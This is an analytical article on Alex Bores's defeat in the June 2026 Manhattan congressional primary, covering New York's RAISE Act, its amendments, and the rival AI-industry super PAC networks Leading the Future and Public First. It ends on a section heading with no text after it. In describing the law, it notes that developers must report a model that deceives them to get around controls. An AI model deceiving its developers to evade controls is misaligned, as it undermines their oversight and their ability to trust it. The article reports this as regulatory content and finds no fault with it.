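# What Alex Bores's defeat in New York's 12th District signals for AI regulation in the 2026 midterms

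## The race, New York's AI law and the two spending networks

On June 23, 2026, Micah Lasher narrowly won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat in the US House of Representatives. Alex Bores finished second.

Bores's defeat drew attention far outside Manhattan because he had co-written New York's AI law as a member of the State Assembly, and because two rival donor networks with ties to the AI industry then paid for advertising in the race. The law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents. One network sought to defeat Bores and the other to elect him, and together with their allies they spent more than $20 million. The primary was an early contest in the 2026 midterms, in which voters chose the whole House and about a third of the Senate on November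 3.

A dispute over who should write the rules for AI lay behind the race. Congress had passed no general law on the subject, and some states had begun to pass their own. A federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Republicans in Congress had tried several times to preempt state AI laws and failed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding those laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order warning states that they risked lawsuits if they regulated AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, called the signing an ostensible act of defiance.

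### The RAISE Act, before and after the governor's changes

Bores sponsored the bill in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025. As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A smaller model trained on the output of such a model also qualified if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

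Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with limited redactions, and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, though the bill did not require an outside auditor. The strictest clause barred a developer from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

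Governor Kathy Hochul did not accept this version. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it, which is called a chapter amendment. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul first proposed replacing the entire bill with nearly the exact text of SB 53, the AI safety law California had adopted that September. She explained in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), however, the sponsors accused technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill the bill or water it down.

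After a stalemate the two sides compromised, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025. She signed the amendment with the final wording on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table compares the June 2025 bill with the amended text, which the New York State Senate printed as S8828. "Weights" are the numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

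| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
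| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

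The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' best-known success, since California allows 15 days and Hochul had proposed the same. But the governor's side gained a good deal in the definition of an incident, which determines what developers must report. The June bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights before anyone was harmed, provided the theft was evidence of greater danger. Under the final law, the developer has to report the theft only if death, injury or catastrophic damage follows. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even before anyone is hurt, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

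Removing the release ban was a bigger change. Under the ban, the attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a developer. The amended clause on violations provides only for fines, and only for failures of disclosure, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own published plan. The switch from computing cost to revenue as the test for coverage also exempted some companies. City & State pointed out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenues.

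The final law is stricter than the earlier bill in a few places. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, half the earlier figure. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only internally. Fees on developers fund the new office, which can write further rules. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it had shown that California's law "is not the ceiling on AI safety." Berman and Oberfield judged that it went no further in substance than California's. The sponsors have the stronger case on reporting times and oversight, but the final law dropped the part of their bill that could have kept a model off the market.

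The state has spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration for developers, and Attorney General Letitia James had set up an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

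### The candidates

The 12th district runs north from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per head in the country, according to the NPR report *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026). It is so heavily Democratic that the June primary in effect chose its next member of Congress. Jerry Nadler, the incumbent, was retiring, and eight Democrats were on the ballot to succeed him.

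Bores, 35, has a master's degree in computer science. He worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and says he left over its work for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. He has represented the Upper East Side in the Assembly since January 2023 and entered the congressional race in October 2025. His campaign centered on AI. In February 2026 he published an eight-point plan for federal policy that included mandatory reporting, independent safety testing, talks with China and contingency plans such as a kill switch. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* described the plan as an attempt to "nationalize" the RAISE Act. He also proposed an "AI Dividend," direct payments to Americans whose jobs AI replaces.

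Lasher was also a member of the Assembly. He had worked for Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both endorsed him, as did many of the district's Democratic clubs (Nichols, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, 2026). He differed little from Bores on AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

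George Conway, a former Republican lawyer and sharp critic of Trump, ran on restoring the rule of law. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy with a large social media following, came third. He complained in an interview that the RAISE Act was "watered down," according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*. A voter who wanted lighter rules for AI therefore had no obvious choice among the top three finishers, which makes it harder to read the result as a verdict on regulation.

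### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the AI money moved through super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Its advertisements for or against a candidate are independent expenditures, which it must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A super PAC can therefore attack one candidate without backing another, as Leading the Future did in Manhattan, where it opposed Bores but endorsed none of his competitors. Gizmodo guessed that the strongest of them did not share the group's views on regulation either.

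Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity have also donated. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it passes money to affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. Think Big ran the campaign against Bores.

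Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First a few months later in direct response to it. The network centers on a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. The network's super PACs include Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backed Bores, and Defending Our Values. In February 2026, Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit. By June, the nonprofit put its total at $80 million.

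Journalists often described the race as OpenAI against Anthropic, which is only roughly right. OpenAI as a company has distanced itself from Brockman's donations. Anthropic gave its money to the nonprofit on the condition that it be spent on public education about AI policy and not on election work, according to a spokesman. Carson told Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (*OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, 2026) that his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. But a gift that covers a group's public education can free other donors' money for campaigns, so the condition does not fully separate Anthropic from the election spending.

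Bores also had help from outside the Public First network. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, set up his own super PAC to support Bores. Another super PAC's backers included teachers' unions and the Working Families Party.

The two networks' stated policies are closer than their advertising suggests. Both accept some safeguards, and both want to protect children online. They disagree mainly over preemption. Leading the Future wants one national framework, and in its mission statement it promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI. Public First defends state laws and has fought efforts to override them while Congress offers nothing in their place. But Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied to CNBC that the group opposes state laws as such, and Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed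 a comprehensive federal approach. They still disagree about how much a federal law would have to contain before it could fairly replace state laws.

### Why Leading the Future accepted the law and opposed its author

Vlasto cited Leading the Future's support for the RAISE Act as proof that the group was not against state laws. Yet it had spent months attacking Bores over that act. According to CNBC, the group supported the version Hochul had weakened and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. The Associated Press reporters Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi wrote instead that the group "acceded" to the modified law and had not forgiven him.

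Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, a month before the signing, when the legislature had passed only the version with the release ban and the $30 million penalty. In a statement that day, quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), the group's leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." The campaign against him was already under way when the compromise removed much of what the group disliked.

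The group may also have kept opposing Bores because of what he would do in Congress, though this is an inference from both sides' positions. The group wants Congress to write a single national standard, and Bores was promising to pursue in Washington some of the requirements he had failed to secure in Albany. If so, the laws he would try to write next mattered more to the group than his authorship of a state law it could accept. This would also explain why the group did not oppose Lasher in the same way, since he had put his name to the same bill but had not made it his cause.

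Many people thought the spending was also meant to make an example of Bores. The precedent was Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies funded in the 2024 elections. It spent about $200 million, supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to hold their value steady against a currency, and made progress on a broader bill that large crypto firms wanted. CNBC presents both developments as results of the spending. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't establish how many votes in Congress the money changed. The model appealed to other industries because a group can influence many legislators while spending in only a few districts, if legislators expect to face a well-funded opponent.

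Molly White, an independent researcher critical of the technology industry, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on federal AI law, so the spending on the Manhattan race made more sense as a message to other candidates. She expected whichever side won to use the victory as a threat. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, published on the day of the vote, reported a similar suspicion that pro-AI interests wanted "an early and brutal example." Larsen said he had joined the race because of threats to make examples of candidates who sought regulation. These accounts come from critics and opponents. Leading the Future publicly argued that Bores's policies were extreme and that Anthropic was trying to buy him a seat.

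### Bores's account of the stakes

Bores took up the idea of a test case early and built much of his campaign on it. When the group singled him out in November 2025, he answered that if its backers feared regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves," as Common Dreams reported. A week later, on November 24, he told CNBC, "They don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever," according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). That overstated his opponents' position, given the framework they said they wanted and the law they later accepted.

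By June, Bores was describing the primary as a decision about AI regulation as a whole. In a statement that the Associated Press published on June 17, 2026, he rejected the idea of a feud between companies and called the race "one ideology versus another: regulate the powerful and protect people, or don't." He made the argument most fully shortly before the vote in an opinion piece for *The Nation*, which Gizmodo quoted on primary day. He wrote that if tens of millions of dollars in attack advertisements could stop a candidate before he reached Congress, "a chilling effect will sweep into every statehouse and every congressional office," and elected officials would understandably try to avoid the subject. He added that Democratic leaders were already advising candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI, and called this "the real wager" in the district.

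Bores's defeat would discourage legislators elsewhere from regulating AI only if they believed that the money beat him and cared more about that risk than about what they stood to gain by regulating. Neither follows automatically from his loss. His rivals disputed the framing of the race from the start. Schlossberg told him in a debate that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" that had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. Carson, whose network was spending millions to elect Bores, said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his own side would win either way. That was hard to reconcile with the claim that everything depended on Bores's election, at least as far as the seat itself was concerned. As for the effect elsewhere, Transformer had predicted in February that if Bores lost, other Democrats would become more fearful of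 AI regulation.

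## How Bores and AI safety advocates read the loss

In the last days before the primary, Brad Carson of Public First said in NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* that if Bores lost by a "very narrow margin," the result would still prove that AI regulation had political support. Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information.

By Carson's standard, either a victory or a "very narrow" defeat for Bores would have shown support for regulation, though Carson didn't say how narrow. He had also said that his side would win whoever took the seat. Only a heavy defeat could have counted against him, but one was possible, so the result is still somewhat informative. If Bores had finished far behind after $8 million in attacks, legislators elsewhere would have had a clear reason not to regulate AI. His close second place is evidence that such an attack doesn't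 ruin every candidate.

The narrow loss is much weaker evidence for what Carson said it would prove. If Manhattan Democrats cared nothing about AI and chose on endorsements, experience and advertising, a sitting Assembly member with millions of dollars of outside advertising behind him could still have come close. If they cared a great deal about AI, they could have voted for Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. A close finish is unsurprising either way, so it is little evidence of how much AI mattered to voters. Carson partly conceded this when he advised NOTUS against "reading too much" into the result because other issues might influence it, a caution that also applies to a narrow loss.

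### Bores before and after the vote

A week before the primary, Bores (2026) predicted in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that his defeat would frighten other politicians, while his victory would show them "that the spending can be withstood" and that a candidate could run on AI. He told NOTUS he hoped people would learn that arguing for strong regulation despite the money was "the winning electoral strategy."

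On election night he drew a hopeful lesson from losing. In a statement that NPR carried, he said that a handful of oligarchs had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race, and that the example was not the one they intended. They had wanted people to be afraid of standing up to them and had learned instead "just how ready people are to push back." (Leading the Future had pledged at least $10 million; most reports put its actual spending at about $8 million.)

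The two positions do not quite contradict each other. Bores had warned of a chilling effect if attack advertisements could "take out a candidate," but he might have lost for other reasons. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. But the positions are consistent only if the advertisements did not lose Bores the 5,000 votes he lacked, and nobody could have known that on election night.

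It is also unclear who had shown they were ready to push back. The attacks were meant to frighten legislators. Voters' enthusiasm for Bores would reassure a legislator in another state only if voters there were likely to feel the same way, and donors' enthusiasm would help only if the donors were willing to fund another campaign.

By September Bores was describing public opinion more cautiously. In *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026), he says most voters already have an answer in mind on subjects like Medicare, while on AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs." If he is right, voters may well dislike the industry but have not yet settled what they want from a candidate. Gioino reports that the defeat helped lead to Who Decides, a nonprofit Bores launched that month with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. The group had raised $10 million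 and hoped to raise $20 million more in 2027. It plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there, and to help advocacy groups trusted by Democrats agree on a minimum agenda for AI. Bores said it would not try to outspend Leading the Future, though he wished he had the resources.

He also reported that the seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, as had 16 members of Congress in the previous week. Fewer politicians would presumably have wanted to talk to him if his defeat had made AI a forbidden subject. But this evidence is limited, because Bores himself is the source and everyone who had approached him was a Democrat. He also linked the contact from members of Congress to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic the week before, rather than to the primary. And a private conversation carries much less political risk than sponsoring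 a bill.

### The argument that the attacks backfired

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation advocacy group Encode AI, made the most specific case that Leading the Future had hurt itself. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

In April, two months before the vote, Eric Neyman wrote that he believed Leading the Future's attacks on Bores had helped the campaign on balance. Neyman had been urging people worried about AI risk to donate to Bores since October 2025, and he posted *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He had originally expected Bores to say little about AI because voters did not give it much weight. After Leading the Future made Bores its main target, Bores talked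 about AI a great deal, and national publications ran articles on why AI billionaires wanted to stop him, coverage that few first-time House candidates get. Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20 percent in October to 30 percent in April, a change he attributed to various small things.

The day before the primary, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued similarly in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy had not worked for AI (Piper, 2026). Neyman and Piper both wrote before anyone knew the result, so the backfire argument cannot be just an excuse Bores's supporters invented after he lost.

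Calvin's before-and-after comparison is still weak evidence for the claim. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores only a few weeks after he entered the race. Most new candidates poll badly at that stage, and many gain support as voters get to know them. The polls are also hard to use because the two networks gave Transformer conflicting surveys in March for its article *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Bores was ahead in Public First's survey but not in Leading the Future's.

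Groups that favored stricter rules also spent more than $18 million on advertisements for Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. His rise could also be explained by the supporting advertisements helping him a lot while the attacks hurt him a little.

These two explanations imply different risks for other legislators. If voters rally to whoever the AI industry attacks, any target stands to gain. If Bores rose because his allies outspent his opponents, a legislator is safe only while someone will pay for a defense. Calvin used both arguments. He told Politico that the money for Bores had undermined the plan to intimidate lawmakers, and that a group that entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" no longer seemed to scare politicians much. He handles state affairs for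 Encode, so he is well placed to hear what legislators think. But he also wants them to keep writing AI bills, and telling them the danger has passed serves that purpose.

Calvin found further support in Leading the Future's reaction. Its election-night statement spoke of "strong and smart guardrails" and did not name Bores. Calvin said of the lack of celebration, "I think they know they were not responsible for it." But the group may equally have held back because the winner had also sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on data centers, or because it thought boasting about the defeat of an AI critic would be unpopular. Its reaction therefore does not show whether its advertisements caused Bores's defeat.

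### Carson's "strategic victory"

After the vote, Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby. He gave Politico several reasons, some stronger than others.

His best evidence was financial. "We showed the strength of the AI safety fundraising movement," he said, and the spending totals support that claim. Before this race, legislators had little reason to think anyone would match Leading the Future's budget, but they now have one example of its opponents spending more than twice as much.

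Carson also claimed that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future, but this is harder to credit to Public First alone. Politico reported that since November the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models, and that OpenAI had begun to support stricter state measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced systems. That change in policy gave OpenAI its own reasons to avoid association with a campaign against the author of an AI safety law.

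Carson also said he would welcome another fight like the one over Bores "because we think it raised AI safety as a salient issue." Salience is how much an issue affects a voter's choice. The race drew attention to AI, but people can read about a subject and hold firm opinions on it and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Supporting Carson's claim therefore requires evidence of how people decided to vote, which press coverage cannot supply.

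Carson had an interest in this account because Public First depends on donors, who are more likely to give again if they think the Bores campaign was a good investment.

### Less hopeful readings

Neyman believed that Leading the Future's attacks were helping Bores, but he feared they would still scare other officials away from AI regulation. He thought Bores would probably lose anyway, and the group could then take credit for the defeat. Neyman wrote that friends who worked on AI policy in Washington had told him the strategy was working. He thought politicians would be wrong to judge the group's strength by this one race, but he expected them to learn "a very different lesson" if Bores won by one percent than if he lost by one percent.

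Even if Calvin is right that the attacks gained Bores votes, the defeat could still discourage other legislators if they believe the attacks lost him votes, which is a serious problem for the hopeful reading. One commenter on Neyman's post replied that politicians and their advisers have strong incentives to get such judgments right, so supporters should publicize the evidence that the attacks helped Bores. Another comment pointed out that attack ads are unpleasant for the target whatever their effect on the result. A legislator might avoid AI for that reason alone, even after seeing proof that the ads don't work.

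Neyman expected Leading the Future to claim credit for Bores's defeat, but in the days after the vote it did not. The group's silence is better evidence about whether the defeat works as a threat to legislators than about the point Calvin used it for, because a threat is less effective if the group behind it will not take credit for carrying it out. Legislators could still make the connection themselves.

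The cost of the campaign is another reason for doubt. Neyman estimated in October 2025 that a $3,500 donation would gain Bores about 12 votes. By April he had lowered the figure to about five, mainly because Bores had raised more than he expected and outside groups were spending much more. At that rate of $700 a vote, another 5,000 votes would have cost $3.5 million, and probably more, since most of the outside money arrived later in the spring. These were one donor's rough guesses about gifts to the campaign rather than super PAC advertising, but they suggest that the last few million dollars spent for Bores bought few votes.

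That money could have gone elsewhere. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on this one candidate. But Carson told Politico that Public First was eager for another expensive fight, and mentioned Colorado, where Manny Rutinel was running for Congress on AI regulation.

Bores's rivals also used his support from people and groups with ties to AI companies against him. In a June debate, Schlossberg accused him of being "in the pocket of big tech," and Lasher said his own lack of backing from any big AI company meant he could handle regulation better. Bores responded by citing the law he had passed, but he had made AI money his main target and now had to explain why some of it was helping him.

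Some of Bores's supporters worried in April that his association with AI safety groups and funders could hurt him. In the comments on Neyman's post, one person suggested that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, could support Bores without harming its reputation because his opponents were so unpopular. The commenter later became less sure and worried that the funder's involvement might turn populist critics of AI against Bores. Another commenter quoted Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had accused the established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development." None of them estimated how many votes the association might lose him, and the debate attacks do not show that it lost him any.

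After the primary, some people in the AI safety community questioned the choice of district. The 12th was certain to elect a Democrat, and the leading Democrats all favored regulation, so even a Bores victory would have replaced one supporter of AI rules with a more committed one. They argued that the money would do more for moderate Democrats who take AI risk seriously and can challenge Republican incumbents. They admitted that AI safety supporters mostly live outside such districts, and that it was too late to recruit candidates for 2026.

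The objection is strong if the aim was to gain a vote in Congress, but weaker if it was to respond to a threat, because Leading the Future chose the target. If Public First had stayed out, legislators would have seen the author of an AI law face the attacks with much less help.

### The claims that need checking

The advocates' hopeful reading depends on these claims:

1. Bores's support grew after November 17, 2025, by more than a new candidate could expect from ordinary campaigning.
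2. The attacks caused much of that growth. If friendly advertising caused it, candidates without rich allies can take little comfort from his result.
3. A substantial number of people voted for Bores because of AI, even though Lasher held similar views.
4. Leading the Future's advertisements did not cost Bores the roughly 5,000 votes by which he lost.
5. Legislators in other places were not frightened, and kept introducing and passing AI bills.
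6. Leading the Future stopped running campaigns of this kind, or Public First could afford to answer them elsewhere.

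## How the industry, the winner and outside commentators read the loss

When Axios asked Leading the Future about Bores's loss, its co-leader Josh Vlasto said the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI with strong guardrails.

The statement was consistent with the group's earlier position. Six days before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that the group supported AI regulation so long as Congress took the lead. But the group's tone was milder than during the campaign, when it had attacked Bores by name.

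In a post on June 23, the day of the vote, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI denied that the super PAC represents the company and predicted that candidates would come to refuse AI money. The denial is right in a narrow sense, since Brockman, not OpenAI, made the donations. But journalists regularly described the group as linked to OpenAI, so the company's reputation was still at stake.

Before the primary, Bores had predicted that politicians would avoid AI as a subject, whereas Achiam thought they would avoid the industry's money. A few politicians were already acting as if Achiam were right. Schlossberg and Lasher had both used Bores's tech-linked support against him in debate. The Information reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, was trying to pass small sums of tech money to colleagues because he figured voters would mind them less than billionaire-size contributions.

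Refusing AI money would give candidates only limited protection. They can return a donation, but a super PAC can advertise on their behalf without permission, and they can only disown the ads. Nobody can turn down money spent only on attacks, as Leading the Future's was in Manhattan. If AI money becomes an embarrassment, groups that support candidates, as Public First did in this race, will suffer more than groups that attack them.

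### Lasher's answer to both companies

In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg reported that Lasher also pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

However, AI had been a small part of his campaign. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes a campaign about his long history in Democratic politics and issues like housing and affordability. In the same speech, he said his top two aims were to renew the Democratic Party and make it a real opposition to Trump, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*. He stood beside Governor Hochul, his former boss, who had insisted on weakening the RAISE Act.

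A congressman with those priorities may vote for an AI bill as reliably as Bores would have, but he is less likely to write one or press colleagues to pass it. Outside observers disagreed about how much one member matters. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, told NPR that this kind of spending helps shape "who is at the table" when legislators draft a law. If Beckel is right, the industry gained when a likely supporter of AI bills won instead of a likely author. Molly White's view was that one junior member matters little, in which case the main thing the money could have bought was its effect on other politicians.

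Lasher rebuked Anthropic as much as OpenAI. Public First and its allies had spent far more on the race than Leading the Future had, and they had spent it supporting his closest rival. That could make him less willing to listen to AI safety groups than his voting record suggests. The damage is probably limited, since NOTUS noted that most of the AI spending focused on Bores rather than the other candidates, and Carson had praised Lasher's views on AI before the vote.

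Lasher could also dismiss both companies because he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. A candidate without such a backer would find it harder to win an expensive race while staying independent of AI money.

### Kovacevich's view that both networks fell short

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, runs Chamber of Progress, a left-of-center technology trade group. He told Rogelberg that neither network got what it wanted. Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First couldn't claim, as it had wanted to, that it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion."

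Public First wanted Bores elected, so his defeat was a clearer failure for it than for Leading the Future, which wanted him to lose. Leading the Future fell short only if it also wanted the seat to go to someone who favored lighter rules, and it had no serious prospect of that because the leading candidates all supported regulation. The most it could gain was a less committed supporter of AI rules in the Manhattan seat and a warning to politicians elsewhere.

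Kovacevich thought the warning was a large part of both sides' purpose. He said super PACs want to help their friends and hurt their opponents, but "they are partly about sending a signal to other politicians." By his account, Leading the Future was signaling that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First that it would give political support to anyone who led one. Both networks did so in Manhattan. On this view, legislators could have learned most of the race's lessons before the votes were counted.

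White put more weight on the outcome because she expected the winning side to use its victory as a threat. Michigan Public published *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an earlier version of the NPR report, on June 22, so she gave that interview before the vote. Vlasto's public statement made no such threat.

Kovacevich was also "not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters," a claim that opinion surveys can test better than one primary can. If he is right, legislators deciding whether to champion AI rules can expect few extra votes for doing so and will think more about who might finance their next opponent. A super PAC can also attack an AI bill's author over whatever subject voters do care about, so its ads need not persuade anyone that the bill was a mistake.

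He was cautious about drawing general lessons. AI money had gone into 35 races by then, and Manhattan was the only one in which the two sides had fought each other. Elsewhere the groups mostly supported incumbents, who usually win anyway, so a long list of victories would prove little. He thought it too early to call either strategy a complete success or failure. (*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November.) He also doubted that another battle like this one was coming. A legislator who writes an AI bill would then be less likely to face such an attack, but also less likely to get $20 million worth of help against it.

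Kovacevich, who heads an industry trade group, blamed the contest on Anthropic, arguing that Leading the Future's founders were responding to the company's efforts to advance state AI laws and that none of this would have happened without those efforts. Carson's side describes Public First as a response to Leading the Future, so each side says the other acted first.

He expected Democrats to take control of Congress and work on bipartisan AI legislation regardless, which would limit the super PACs' influence on the law itself. Rogelberg adds that a slow Congress favors Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favors Anthropic and Public First. But those two conditions tend to occur together, since states pass their own laws while Congress does nothing. Leading the Future says it wants to replace that patchwork with a national standard.

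### Victory, draw or Pyrrhic victory

Press verdicts on the race varied mainly because journalists judged it by different standards. Those who focused on Bores's defeat tended to call it a win for the industry. City & State, which covers New York politics, opened its report by naming OpenAI among the night's winners, along with Lasher, Bloomberg and the West Side of Manhattan. NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election and a disappointment for Public First.

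Yildirim (2026), in *AI Super PAC's First Major Target Loses New York Congressional Primary*, wrote that the AI lobby "got what they paid for." But Yildirim added that stricter federal regulation was still possible, because Leading the Future had endorsed no other candidate and the winner had co-sponsored the act that made Bores a target.

"Got what they paid for" also suggests that the payment produced the result, which nobody had established. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* said it was unclear whether the attention had brought Bores closer to victory or further from it. Katie Harbath, a consultant who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, had told NPR that the groups' spending was "a real experiment" in whether such money can sway races. The Manhattan race was a poor place for that experiment because two networks were spending on opposite sides,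 a third donor was spending heavily on the favorite, and there was no comparable race without the money.

The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) declared a draw, noting that Bores's popularity had surged after the super PAC targeted him. According to a summary of the article by AInauten News (2026), the attacks made him a national figure on AI regulation and he easily beat better-known candidates such as Schlossberg and Conway, while Lasher's advantage came from local politics. In May, The Verge had already described Bores as a front-runner who had got there without a massive advertising campaign of his own. This is some evidence that the attacks and the resulting coverage helped him, but it does not separate their effect from that of outside groups' advertisements.

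Calling the contest between the two networks a draw is reasonable, but it is less useful to a legislator who wants to know what happens to people who write AI laws, because Bores himself lost.

The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future because the group had turned what should have been a sleepy race into national news and had probably made voters think more about AI before November. The race would have drawn attention even without AI money, since a Kennedy and a well-known critic of Trump were running for an open Manhattan seat and Bloomberg had put in $10 million, but the coverage would have been about other things. NPR also said that the advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile.

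More attention to AI hurts Leading the Future only if it changes what candidates do. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist who works with Liccardo and another California congressman, Ro Khanna, believed it would. He told The Information that every candidate, "from city council to president," would now have to say how they planned to stop AI from replacing people and their way of life, which he called "a litmus test for other candidates going forward."

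Teboe's forecast and Bores's warning that politicians would avoid the subject could both come true, though they seem to conflict. The question Teboe expected voters to ask is mostly about jobs. A candidate could answer it by promising to protect workers, without proposing that AI developers publish safety plans or report incidents. Candidates would then talk about AI more than before but still avoid the kind of law Bores wrote.

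Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic." Its main evidence was Doug Fiefia, a Republican who won his Utah state Senate race the same day. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned against AI super PACs and tech oligarchs' money. He said he would keep working on the issue in the Senate.

Fiefia's victory shows that a Republican can defy his own party's administration on AI and still win. It is weaker evidence about super PACs, since Axios reports pressure from the White House but no advertising campaign against him on the scale of the one in Manhattan. In another Utah race covered in the same article, criticizing the industry was not enough to win. State legislator Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a huge proposed data center a central issue against Representative Blake Moore, who had not directly opposed it,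 but Moore won.

### Why a defeat might deter others whatever its cause

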